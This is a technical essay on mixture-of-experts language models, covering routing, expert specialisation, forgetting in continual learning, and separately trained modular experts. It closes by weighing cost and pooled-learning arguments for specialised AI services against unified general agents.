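Inside the model, a token is a list of numbers, which the router uses to calculate a score for each expert. Suppose the word "bank" reaches a layer with four experts and gets scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The results are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the top two experts and skips the others. It then rescales the top two experts' probabilities to add up to 1, which gives weights of 0.73 and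 0.27.

Each expert returns a list of numbers as long as x. If the first number is 10 from one expert and −2 from the other, the combined list starts with 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × (−2), or about 6.8. In general, the output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the selected experts, gᵢ is an expert's weight and Eᵢ(x) is what it returns. The layer adds y to x and passes the sum to the next layer, where another router selects from another set of experts. Some designs skip the rescaling, and many include a shared expert that processes every token.

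In training, a token adjusts only those experts that processed it. An expert that gets more tokens early on therefore improves faster, so the router favours it even more and the others stay undertrained. Developers prevent this with load balancing. A common method, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) use in *EMO*, adds a penalty to the training objective:

n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. When each token goes to two of four experts, the penalty is 2 if all four receive the same number of tokens, and 4 if the router divides all its probability between the same two experts for every token.

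### What sparsity saves

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading open-weight release of late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as did its predecessor, Kimi K3. The table compares Kimi K3, which activates 104 billion parameters per token, with two hypothetical dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It excludes the compute needed for attention over long texts.

| Model | Operations to run one token | Storage at 2 bytes per weight | H100s needed to hold the weights |
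|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 104 billion parameters | 208 billion | 0.2 terabytes | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 208 billion | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| Dense, 2.8 trillion parameters | 5.6 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |

Sparsity cuts the computation to a twenty-seventh of what a dense model of the same total size would need, in both training and use. Sparsity saves no memory, because the next token may be routed to any of the experts. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 896 routed experts in each of Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts layers, 16 of them active. If tokens were routed at random, a hundred tokens would use more than 80 per cent of a layer's experts, and 256 would use 99 per cent.

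Sparse experts weaken the claim that updates take more computation as a model grows. A developer can add experts to give the model room for more knowledge while keeping the computation per token nearly the same. A separate specialist model still needs less memory, which matters most to customers who have to host their own model.

### What experts specialise in

Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens by the experts they used. In a standard mixture of experts, the groups corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, rather than to subjects such as medicine. The tokens of any one document were scattered across many groups.

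*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) measured how much the choice of expert reveals about the kind of text. The text was equal parts web pages, books, mathematics, code and German, so identifying a token's source takes 2.32 bits of information. In a standard model with 500 million active parameters, knowing which expert the router selected provided 0.25 bits on average, about a tenth of that.

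The experts were still far from interchangeable. In another test, Chu and colleagues gave each token the experts that the router had selected for a different token in the same text. In a model with a billion active parameters, this cut the typical probability of the correct next token about 90-fold. Tokens in the same text usually concern the same subject, so what the experts had learned must depend heavily on the individual token.

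Specialisation by task can appear in deeper layers. *SAME* (2026) examined a model with eight experts that learned a series of tasks involving images and text. In the first layer, every task used the experts about equally. By layer 20, one expert received a weight of 0.242 on one task, about twice its equal share, but the other seven together still received about three-quarters of the weight.

### EMO's groups of experts

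Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of California, Berkeley designed EMO so that groups of experts would specialise by subject without subject labels. Earlier projects such as FlexOlmo assigned experts to subjects in advance, which requires labels for the training data and fixes the divisions before anyone knows which will be useful.

EMO relies on most documents sticking to one subject. During training, the model averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document and selects a pool of the experts with the highest averages, for example 32 out of 128. Each token in that document can then use only experts from the pool. Documents about medicine tend to get similar pools, so those experts are trained more on medical text.

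Load balancing could have prevented each document from using only its own pool of experts, because developers often calculate the load-balancing penalty over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many documents at once, so that the whole collection used all the experts while each document used only its pool. They also varied the pool size at random, because a model trained with one size worked badly with others.

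EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which one billion are active, and was trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers also trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data for comparison. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly higher than the standard model on one of five sets of benchmarks and slightly lower on the other four. On school mathematics problems, for example, EMO scored 12.0 per cent and the standard model scored 13.9 per cent.

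The researchers then kept only the experts that each subject used most and deleted the rest.

| Experts kept | Loss in EMO | Loss in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | About 1 percentage point | About 10 points |
| 12.5 per cent | About 3 points | About 15 points |

The full models scored only about 42 per cent on one of the main tests, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent, so a loss of 15 points leaves them barely above chance. *EMO* (2026), Ai2's announcement of the model, reports that one prompt with a few worked examples was enough to select a group of experts that did as well as one chosen with a full validation set.

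A hospital could therefore run the medical part of such a model with much less memory, and might also be able to update that part separately. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues extracted 32 experts, trained them further and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the extracted part had. Ai2 still lists updating such modules without disrupting the full model as an open problem. EMO is 200 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is uncertain how well the method would work in a leading model.

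### Whether sparse models forget less

The two-weight network described earlier would have kept its old answer if a router had sent the new question to a different expert.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, studied simple linear models in which tasks arrive one at a time from a fixed pool. The router sends all the data for a task to one expert while the others stay unchanged. They proved that, after enough rounds, each expert specialises in one task or a group of similar tasks, and forgetting settles at a small constant. But the developer has to stop training the router at some point, or the system may never settle. Adding experts lengthens the exploration period and does not necessarily improve the result.

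A language model differs from this setting because its router selects experts for each token separately, and texts on different subjects use many of the same experts. Many of the weights active for a token are also not routed at all. If Kimi K3's routed experts are all the same size, about 49 billion of the 104 billion weights active for a token belong to the experts selected for it. The other 55 billion, which include attention, are used for every token, so an update on any subject can change them.

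Experiments have found a modest benefit. In *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained four mixtures of experts, each with about 500 million active parameters out of 2 billion, and a dense model that needed the same computation per token. They trained all five models on 400 billion tokens of mostly English web text, then on another 200 billion tokens, of which 60 per cent were German and 40 per cent were replayed from the first stage.

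The typical probability of the correct next token in the original kind of text fell by about 4 per cent with the best mixture of experts and by 6 per cent with the dense model. It fell by 65 per cent when that mixture of experts trained on German without replay. Thérien and colleagues think the mixture of experts forgot less than the dense model because it had more parameters in total, and do not attribute the difference to routing. They also found that continued training with replay performed about as well as retraining from scratch on both datasets, using a third of the computing.

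Chu and colleagues compared two models that started with similar accuracy, a dense model with a billion parameters and a mixture of experts with half as many active parameters. They trained each model separately on books, mathematics, code and German, using half a billion tokens of each. The dense model forgot 21 per cent more on average. When a quarter of the training data was replayed from the original source, both models forgot about 70 per cent less, but they also learned about 6 per cent less of the new material. For a developer who wants to limit forgetting, replay therefore matters more than whether the model is sparse.

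Small models with experts can still forget a lot. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, trained a 600-million-parameter model with added experts on the eight TRACE datasets in turn. Its scores on earlier datasets fell by an average of 11.2 points, although the experts shared the work equally.

Chen and colleagues traced part of the problem to the router's input. Attention combines information about a token's subject, position, frequency and other features into one list of numbers, which the router uses to choose an expert. Many different combinations of features therefore lead to the same expert, and training on one can damage what the expert learned from another. The experts that handled the most varied combinations tended to forget the most. When they divided the list into parts and gave each part its own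 router and experts, the average loss fell from 11.2 to 4.5 points, but in an 8-billion-parameter model it fell only from 5.5 to 5.1.

Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, also found substantial forgetting in two mixture-of-experts designs trained in turn on web text, encyclopedia articles and mathematics problems. Both forgot more than Khadangi's own design, which adds a memory and replay. Removing the memory from that design caused the largest increase in forgetting.

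### Router drift

A model can lose access to an ability even if the expert that supplied it has not changed. Suppose an update to an earlier layer slightly alters the numbers that represent "bank", so that the four scores become 2, 0.4, 0.6 and −1. The third expert now replaces the second, although nobody has retrained the router or either expert. Researchers call this kind of change "router drift".

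Drift was common in Chu and colleagues' standard mixture of experts. When they froze the routers and trained the rest of the model on new kinds of text, the selected experts still changed for 21.7 per cent of tokens, because the routers' inputs had changed. When they trained the routers too, this rose to 30.7 per cent. Some drift is normal, since further training on only the original kind of text changed 11 per cent of the selections.

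A simplified mathematical model by Chu and colleagues shows how attention can cause forgetting even with perfect routing. When the model learns one category of text, training changes an attention component that it also uses for other categories. Chu's team tried to reduce this forgetting with a design called NESTOR, which divides attention into routed modules, each with its own experts. NESTOR forgot only 3 per cent less than the standard mixture of experts in tests without replay, and 5 per cent less in tests with it. Most of the forgetting in these models must therefore have some other cause, or come from parts that NESTOR still shares between categories.

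It is unclear where in the network drift does the most harm. Thérien and colleagues found that routing changed most in the early layers, and that the model trained without replay had both the largest changes there and the most forgetting. *SAME* instead found stronger drift in deep layers than in early ones. The two studies used very different training, so a developer cannot safely assume that freezing one part of the network will solve the problem.

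Routing may also become harder as a system learns more tasks. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a system on a sequence of 100 image-recognition tasks. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a single router, enlarged for each new task, replaced the separate routers that the system normally adds. This is some evidence of the difficulty, but a developer can apparently reduce it by adding routers within one system.

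*LEGO* proposes adding experts instead. Its training method steers text from the new subject towards the added experts and limits changes to the old ones. The added experts need not increase computation per token, but they take up memory.

Reinforcement learning creates another difficulty because the router may select different experts if the weights change between generating an answer and training on it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that some experts that helped produce the answer may then receive no direct correction, while others that did not help are adjusted. The proposed remedy measures how far the routes for each answer have diverged and filters the training data accordingly. This adds a calculation to each update but does not require separate models.

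### An expert is not a service

A service in Drexler's sense performs a task for a client and delivers a bounded result. An ordinary expert receives a list of numbers for one token in one layer and returns another list, which is of no use outside the model. It has no client, no goal and no way to detect whether the user's task is finished. It has no separate owner, because whoever controls the model controls all of its experts.

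Kimi K3 has about 82,000 routed experts across 92 layers, but Moonshot AI describes it as a single "agentic model". If a user tells it to build up a publishing house, the whole model processes the text containing that goal, and experts throughout the network contribute to each step of the plan. Dividing the calculations among experts need not limit the goal, so a model can be highly modular inside and still act as one agent.

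EMO's groups of experts are closer to services because they can work without the rest of the model. If a clinic used a medical group only to answer patients' questions, the group would be providing a service. But someone else could run the same group as an agent by giving it tools and an open-ended goal.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts for some users, such as those for gambling in a children's app, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge that could be misused. This would limit what the model could do for those users, but the model could still pursue an open-ended goal with the remaining experts.

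## Experts trained and updated separately

EMO's developers trained its experts together and separated them afterwards. Other researchers train experts separately, sometimes on data that different organisations keep private, then combine them into one model. If the combined model works well, developers can update its knowledge of one field by retraining only one expert, as premise 3 of the cost argument requires.

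### Training beside a common partner

Experts in the same model exchange lists of numbers, so they face the problem Millidge described, in which parts that keep learning separately lose the ability to communicate. In an extreme case, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model heavily on different fields and then averaged the copies' weights. The original model scored 31.3 out of 100 over a range of tests, and the averaged model scored 6.5.

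In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training every expert alongside the same frozen parts. They first trained a general model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. Suppose a newspaper wants to contribute its archive without handing it over. It takes a copy of the general model and duplicates the feedforward network in each layer. It then freezes attention and one of the two networks, the public expert, and trains the other on the archive. The new expert has to learn to produce outputs that the frozen parts can use. A hospital's expert learns to fit the same frozen parts, so the two experts should also work together, despite being trained separately.

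The router needs a list of numbers for each expert, which it compares with a token to calculate the expert's score. The newspaper starts with an average of numerical summaries of its articles and refines the list during training. To assemble the model, the developer stacks the lists from all contributors. Each private expert has so far been compared only with the public one, so Shi and colleagues lower the private experts' scores slightly to make up for the missing comparisons. They can also tune the router on public documents that resemble the private ones.

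If the newspaper later withdraws, the developer deletes its expert and its entry in the router. No other expert has trained on the archive, so nothing needs retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed their news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

The full model combined the public expert with seven others and had 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. Its average score was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That is a relative gain of 24 per cent, although the paper's headline figure is 41 per cent. A smaller test added three experts, for mathematics, code and educational text, and compared ways of combining them.

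| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| A language model sends each question to one specialist | 40.8 at best |
| Several specialists' predictions averaged | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One mixture of experts trained on pooled data, with the same computing | 46.3 |
| The same, with twice the computing and all the data | 51.5 |

The second row is closest to the arrangement that O'Neill and Partridge expect. That arrangement scored much lower than FlexOlmo, which can combine several experts on each token. Choosing the wrong specialist lowered scores considerably because the specialists had forgotten a lot. The code specialist averaged 27.5, about nine points below the public model it came from. A current language model would probably choose better than the small ones that Shi and colleagues used, but it would still have to pick a single specialist for a question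 that needed two.

FlexOlmo also shows how much training specialists can avoid by sharing a base. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model was trained on. Seven organisations would use 7.35 trillion tokens in total if each trained a model from scratch and then specialised it, but only 1.35 trillion if they shared a base.

### Shrinking the experts

Each full-size expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters to FlexOlmo, which becomes a problem when many organisations contribute. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a Danish project that had this problem. The project aims to have hospitals, universities and public bodies contribute experts trained on data they cannot share, and to let users run the resulting model on their own machines.

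*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the full-size experts with adapters. Each adapter keeps only the main components of the difference between a private expert's weights and the public expert's, and making it required no new training. The smaller model had 10.75 billion parameters and averaged 47.2 on the paper's tests, compared with 33.27 billion and 45.5 for the version with full-size experts.

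The best adapter size depended on the subject, with creative writing needing rank 16 and mathematics rank 2,048. Tests of reasoning generally needed higher ranks than tests of knowledge. Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks using some of the tests they report, so the smaller model's lead may be partly luck. They also started from experts that Shi and colleagues had already trained at full size, so their result shows that adapters can store what those experts learned, but not that training adapters from the start would work as well.

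### Four fields added to a finished model

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text. Morrison and colleagues extended FlexOlmo's method to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse dangerous requests. They used their version, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), to add mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a fully trained chat model.

The mathematics and code experts were trained in three stages. The first, mid-training, was further text prediction on up to 50 billion tokens from the expert's field. The second was training to imitate worked answers, and the third was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The tool-use and safety experts were trained only to imitate answers.

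FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the new expert failed in the later stages of training. Tool use relies on special tokens that mark a function call, and the tool-use expert scored only 20.3 on its own subject with the input and output layers frozen, compared with 46.4 when they were unfrozen. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress unless attention could change as well. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage, then averages the experts' slightly different versions of those layers when it assembles the model. Finally, it trains the router on a 5 per cent sample of the worked answers from all the fields.

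Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with several ways of training a single model on the same fields. The overall score averages seven categories, four of which are shown here.

| Model | Overall | Maths | Code | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Initial model trained further on each field in turn, without mid-training | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
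| Model retrained on all fields, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Model retrained on all fields, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

The model that scored 50.5 is the fairer comparison with BAR, because the one that scored 47.8 lacked a training stage that BAR's mathematics and code experts had. The higher-scoring model beat BAR mainly on code and chat. BAR did better on safety, which Morrison and colleagues attribute to training its experts separately. In an ordinary sequence, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code weakens the effects of earlier safety training.

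The models compared also differ in size. Judging by FlexOlmo's experts, BAR's assembled model has about 24 billion parameters, and it used all of them for every token to reach 49.1. The retrained models have 7 billion, and one of BAR's size might have done considerably better. The assembled model also scored ten points lower on chat than the model Morrison and colleagues started with, although they say that BAR allows updates with "no degradation to existing domains".

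BAR's best evidence that updates can need little retraining comes from replacing one expert at a time. Morrison and colleagues first built the model with a code expert trained on older data, then replaced it with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. They also replaced a mathematics expert trained only to imitate answers with one that had reinforcement learning too, and the mathematics score rose from 43.2 to 56.2. In both cases, no other category fell by more than half a point. The gains come from better training, which could also help a single model, but BAR achieved them without changing the other four experts.

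### Linear and quadratic costs

Morrison and colleagues argue that the total training needed to add fields grows linearly with BAR and quadratically with retraining. The two approaches correspond to the first and last rows of the earlier table, which covers ten, a hundred and a thousand fields. If one field takes an amount of training c, adding BAR's four fields one at a time takes 4c with BAR and 10c with retraining (c + 2c + 3c + 4c).

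The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the alternative to BAR is to retrain on everything after every change. A developer can also train the existing model on the new field and replay some old data, which takes far less compute. None of BAR's baselines combines mid-training with replay in this way. BAR relies on something like replay too, because each expert also trains on general examples from the initial model's training. Without them, the mathematics expert's overall score after the imitation stage was 25.8 instead of 36.8.

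The training BAR needs also grows somewhat faster than linearly as fields are added. Each time an expert changes, the router has to train on a sample from every field. That sample grows with the number of fields, so the router's total training grows quadratically, as the total did for 5 per cent replay. The amounts are small at first because the sample includes only worked answers, not the much larger mid-training data.

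Replacing the base costs more because, as Morrison and colleagues acknowledge, a new anchor currently means retraining every expert. Suppose a developer adds a hundred fields and moves to a better base after every ten. Training each expert once costs 100c. Retraining the existing experts at each of the nine changes of base costs 10c, then 20c, and so on up to 90c, which adds 450c. The total is 550c, not counting the bases themselves. Retraining a single model on all the fields so far after every ten additions would also cost 550c, starting at 10c and rising by 10c each time to 100c. The modular developer therefore saves no training, but can release each new field without waiting for the next batch of ten.

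Even if the base stays the same, correcting the general examples that all the experts trained on may require updating every expert. Testing is also hard to confine to one field, because replacing an expert that went through reinforcement learning changes the averaged attention layers and the router, and every token passes through both. A careful developer would therefore repeat the safety tests even after updating only the code expert.

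Running the model can use up much of the computing saved in training. BAR scored 48.2 with four of its five experts active but 36.8 with three, and its mathematics score fell from 55.1 to 19.5. The mathematics expert and the anchor scored 55.8 on mathematics as a separate pair, so mathematics does not need four experts. Morrison and colleagues say that better routing is needed. Until routing improves, each new field increases the computing needed for every answer, including answers about other fields. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations by the 6N rule. One more active expert uses that much computing once the model has processed about 240 billion tokens for users.

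### Routing between adapters

A developer can avoid averaging shared layers by keeping the whole base frozen and training a separate adapter for each kind of task. *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) chooses between the adapters without training a router. It runs a sample of the new data through the frozen base and averages the resulting numbers into a fingerprint of the data. If the fingerprint is close to a stored one, CaLLM uses the adapter that goes with it. Otherwise it starts a new adapter, or overwrites the least-used one if there is no room.

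Celik and colleagues tested CaLLM on the eight TRACE datasets with a 12-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average score after all eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Base model without training | 0.29 |
| One adapter trained on each task in turn | 0.16 |
| TreeLoRA, which links adapters for related tasks | 0.39 |
| CaLLM | 0.41 |

The reported training computation for CaLLM is 7,339 trillion operations, the same as for the single adapter, plus about 0.5 per cent for routing. This total looks far too low. At about 4N operations per token, it would cover only about 150,000 tokens, or fewer than four for each of the 40,000 training examples. But the two methods should need about the same amount of computation, because CaLLM trains only one adapter at a time.

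The results behind this average varied widely between tasks. CaLLM raised accuracy on science questions from 0.35 to 0.81, but lowered it on a Chinese test of recognising opinions from 0.62 to 0.43. TreeLoRA did far better on two arithmetic tasks, averaging 0.60 against CaLLM's 0.28, which Celik and colleagues attribute to the way it combines related skills. On a second benchmark, with 19 dialogue tasks, no method beat the untrained base model.

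CaLLM also needed enough adapters to avoid forgetting. It forgot nothing with eight adapters for the eight tasks, but with only four, unrelated tasks shared an adapter and scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.19. When examples from all the tasks arrived mixed together, however, four adapters did slightly better than eight, because each adapter kept training on old tasks alongside new ones.

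*Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mohta, Ak and colleagues, 2025) measured the training time of a system with a 2-billion-parameter model and a router that chose an adapter for each token. Learning four tasks involving images and text took 10.6 GPU-hours, compared with 10.0 for training one model on the tasks in turn and 28.7 for joint retraining. The system scored slightly lower than joint retraining on three of the tasks. For example, it correctly judged whether a sentence matched a picture 80.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.6 per cent for joint retraining.

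The 28.7 hours again depends on how often the developer retrains. The first task took 2.5 hours, so training on the first task, then the first two, then three, then all four would take about 25 hours. Waiting for all four tasks and training on them once would take about 10 hours, much the same as training separate adapters. Replay took 13.5 hours, but Mohta and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison of accuracy.

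Adapters can be much smaller than usual. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) uses 82,000 parameters per task on a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 6.55 million for an ordinary adapter. Its router takes seconds to fit for each new task. Even thousands of these adapters need very little storage, and routing among them takes very little compute. The remaining work is training the adapters and retraining them when the base model changes.

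### When the base is replaced

*Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out that when a developer replaces a base model, the owners of its adapters must retrain or discard them unless there is a way to transfer them to the new model.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, estimate that a provider with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 GPU-hours to retrain them all, at four hours each. At $3 an hour that is $24,000. A large provider could easily afford this if the base changed once a year, but might not want to pay it every week. Xu and colleagues found that old adapters did worse on an updated base than on the original, though still better than no adapter. Their method starts training from a weighted combination of the old adapter and the change in the base. On one language task, it reached the target accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours for a new adapter trained from scratch. The updates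 were mild, however. Xu and colleagues lacked the hardware to retrain the whole base, so they simulated each update with a separate adapter.

A new generation of models can change much more. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied personal adapters on phones, such as one that tags films the way its owner would. Between Qwen3-1.7B and its successor, the number of layers fell from 28 to 24, most of the attention layers changed type, and the vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, so the old adapter cannot be loaded. It can be loaded after a refresh that changes only the weights, but Chen and colleagues found that its accuracy then fell by 7.2 points and that it got 23 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong.

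One remedy is to transfer the old model's behaviour instead of its weights. Before the phone deletes the old base model, the old personal model tags a set of stored film descriptions. The phone then trains an adapter for the new base to give the same tags with the same degrees of confidence. This method kept the old accuracy across three generation changes of the base model, and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the owner's original tags. On one phone, the transfer took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery.

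The same idea might work for a company's specialist, since a new model can learn from an old one's answers even if their internal designs differ. But film tagging has only 15 possible answers, and retraining on the original examples remained better when the task was writing headlines. A medical or programming expert would have to answer a far wider range of questions to transfer its knowledge. Cursor would face a similar problem if it moved Composer to another base model.

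### How separate the experts are

Premise 3 holds best for a developer who keeps the same base and wants to improve one of a few fields. BAR's code expert is the clearest example. The evidence does not cover hundreds of fields, where the quadratic cost of retraining would become serious. FlexOlmo has eight experts and BAR has five, and their bases are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tests also mostly cover one field at a time. Writing software to calculate drug doses for a hospital requires medicine, mathematics, code and safety together, and when the result is wrong, it may be unclear which expert to retrain.

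Developers must also choose the fields before training starts, a requirement that EMO was designed to remove. If a new rule is relevant to both a tax-law expert and an accounting expert, the developer has to add it to both or rely on the router to select the one that has it.

FlexOlmo, BAR and the adapter systems each produce a single model whose parts all derive from the same base model. Each contains several networks if we count the sets of weights that can be trained separately, but none of the experts can run without the shared layers, and a flaw in the base can affect them all. Ownership is easier to divide, since a newspaper, for example, can train its own expert, decide who may use it and withdraw it later, though it still depends on whoever maintains the base.

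## What is gained by learning in one shared system

The experts in FlexOlmo and BAR depend on a base model first trained on general text. A developer who divided a system completely would have to pay for that training again for every specialist. The specialists would also stop learning from one another's tasks.

### Paying for general knowledge once

The researcher Matthew Barnett illustrated the first of these costs with a deliberately simple example. In it, building an AI from scratch for any one task, such as translation, driving or stacking boxes, costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For n tasks, the separate systems cost $1,000n billion and the general route costs $(999 + n) billion.

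| Tasks | Each built from scratch | General model plus adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The two routes cost the same for one task, and the general model is cheaper from the second task onwards. Barnett chose the numbers to argue that separate systems would automate the economy one task at a time, whereas the general model would make almost every task cheap to automate at once.

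The result depends on how much a developer saves by building something narrow. If the general model costs G, each adaptation costs a, and a specialist built from scratch costs s, the general route is cheaper when the number of tasks, n, is greater than G / (s − a). If a specialist cost $10 billion instead of $1 trillion, the two routes would break even at 111 tasks, and at $2 billion they would break even at 999. If a specialist cost no more than an adaptation, the general model would never pay for itself. Specialists for much office work would probably be near the expensive end, because a system that drafts contracts, for example, needs most of the language and background knowledge that a general model has.

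This is a strong argument against building every specialist from scratch, but the cost argument does not depend on building them that way. O'Neill and Partridge's specialists could start from one base model and then learn separately. But if a developer replaced the base model every year and had to adapt each new one to a thousand tasks, the adaptations would cost $1 trillion a year in Barnett's example, about as much as the base model itself.

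Barnett nevertheless expected AI systems to specialise, because general models cost more to run. Once a company has adapted a model to a task, the company will want to compress it as far as the task allows. A translation model might need far less computing power than a model that runs a company, for which greater breadth may always be worth paying for.

On the assumptions used earlier, running a trillion tokens through a model with 32 billion active parameters costs about $133,000, and a model a tenth of that size costs about $13,000. If the small model cost $40,000 to make, it would pay for itself after about 330 billion tokens, the equivalent of 2.5 million long books. A popular translation service could reach that total, but one firm's contract checker probably would not. Like the cost argument, this reasoning leads to many small networks, but the saving comes from running small models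 instead of a large one, so it would exist even if none of them learned anything after release.

### Experience from many copies

Drexler devoted a chapter of his 2019 report to pooled experience, with self-driving cars as the main example. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and used the cars' experience to improve the software centrally. A company with N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time it would take with one car, and each car's share of the training cost is also 1/N.

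Suppose a car meets a certain kind of awkward junction once in 10 million miles. A car that drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it once in a thousand years, while a fleet of 100,000 such cars would meet it about a hundred times a year. It would be impractical for people to advise every car separately each time it met something new, but in a shared system one piece of advice can correct the whole fleet. The company can also test a new version before any car uses it.

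The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a million copies of Kimi K2.5 each produce a million tokens of useful experience. Training one shared model on all of it would cost about $400,000, or 40 cents per copy. A private update would cost each user about the same, but the model would learn only from that user's experience. Training a million separate networks on the full trillion tokens each, so that every one learned everything, would cost $400 billion.

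Pooling lets copies gather experience faster, but it doesn't shorten the wait for results. If it takes five years to find out whether a bridge repair has lasted, a thousand copies can learn from a thousand repairs, but they still have to wait five years. For pooling to help, the copies also need to be doing similar work, a condition Drexler included in his claim.

Because of that condition, pooling supports bounded services as well as it supports agents. A translation company can collect corrections from millions of users and train the next version on them, while each copy's work remains bounded. Drexler's cars are agents in the sense that they observe their surroundings and act, but each trip ends. Pooling gives the translation company a reason to run many copies of one translator, but not to train the translator and the car as one system.

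That would require learning to transfer from one kind of task to another. In his next chapter, Drexler doubts that anyone would get the best results by training one undifferentiated system both to converse wittily and to drive. He does suggest that a driving system might learn about children chasing balls, who are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, from a separate component that models how people behave. He expected services to share such components, with each component focused on its own subject.

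In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models, a single general technology, now translated, summarised, wrote code and answered medical questions. He regarded general models with further training as an even broader form of pooled learning than he had described. These models, he thought, weakened his argument that one system with many functions would be too complex, but did not refute it, and he thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

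Drexler later accepted that far fewer networks might be needed than he had expected, but he still favoured giving them bounded tasks. Companies still used prompts and further training to give general models particular jobs, so the models' generality had made specialised services easier to provide. He also knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer.

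It is uncertain how much a model gains from learning different tasks together. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, podcast episode, November 2025). He expected a student who did well after 100 hours to have the better career, because that student's ability would carry over to other work. If he is right about the models, a unified learner would currently gain less from varied experience than a person would, and better learning methods would strengthen the case for building a unified learner.

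### Niches or a learner in every job

Sutskever expected a future AI that, like an eager 15-year-old, could learn any job but would not know every job at the start. He thought it was 5 to 20 years away. Patel asked why the benefits would not all go to the company that built it first.

Patel supposes that one company builds such a learner before its rivals do. The company places a copy in every job in the economy and merges what the copies learn there. The resulting single model can do every job, and Patel considers it functionally superintelligent even if it never improves its own learning algorithm.

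Sutskever observes that when one company made an advance with earlier AI systems, others soon produced something similar. If that continues, several companies will have capable learners and will compete by specialising, as firms and species do. One might become the best at litigation and another at some other complicated area of the economy. Each lead would last because it took a great deal of computing and experience to gain, and a newcomer would not want to learn it all from the beginning.

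Patel objected that a human-like learner could also learn its rivals' fields. Sutskever agreed, but said it would lack the learning its rivals had accumulated. Patel replied that the niches would form only if many companies had the learner at the same time, because a company that had it first could start a copy in every field. Sutskever called this argument valid, but had a strong intuition that this would not happen.

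The high cost of expertise does not by itself create niches. Suppose it takes $1 billion and two years of work with customers to become expert in one field. A newcomer has good reason to avoid a field that already has a leader. But a company with $100 billion and a two-year lead could enter a hundred fields at once, and the same expense and delay would discourage rivals from entering any of them. Niches are more likely if the lead lasts only six months, or if the company can afford only ten fields.

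Experience may be harder to obtain than computing power. A learner that specialises in litigation needs access to real disputes, and a law firm may not want to share its cases with a company that also works for its opponents. Such reluctance would support Sutskever's prediction even if one company were well ahead in the underlying technology.

The niches Sutskever describes are filled by companies, which need not use modular services to fill them. The leading company in litigation could use the same kind of general learner as every other company and give it an open-ended goal, such as increasing market share. Sutskever also said that an AI can be both narrow and useful, and a narrow AI is closer to a service, but his argument from competition does not depend on that claim.

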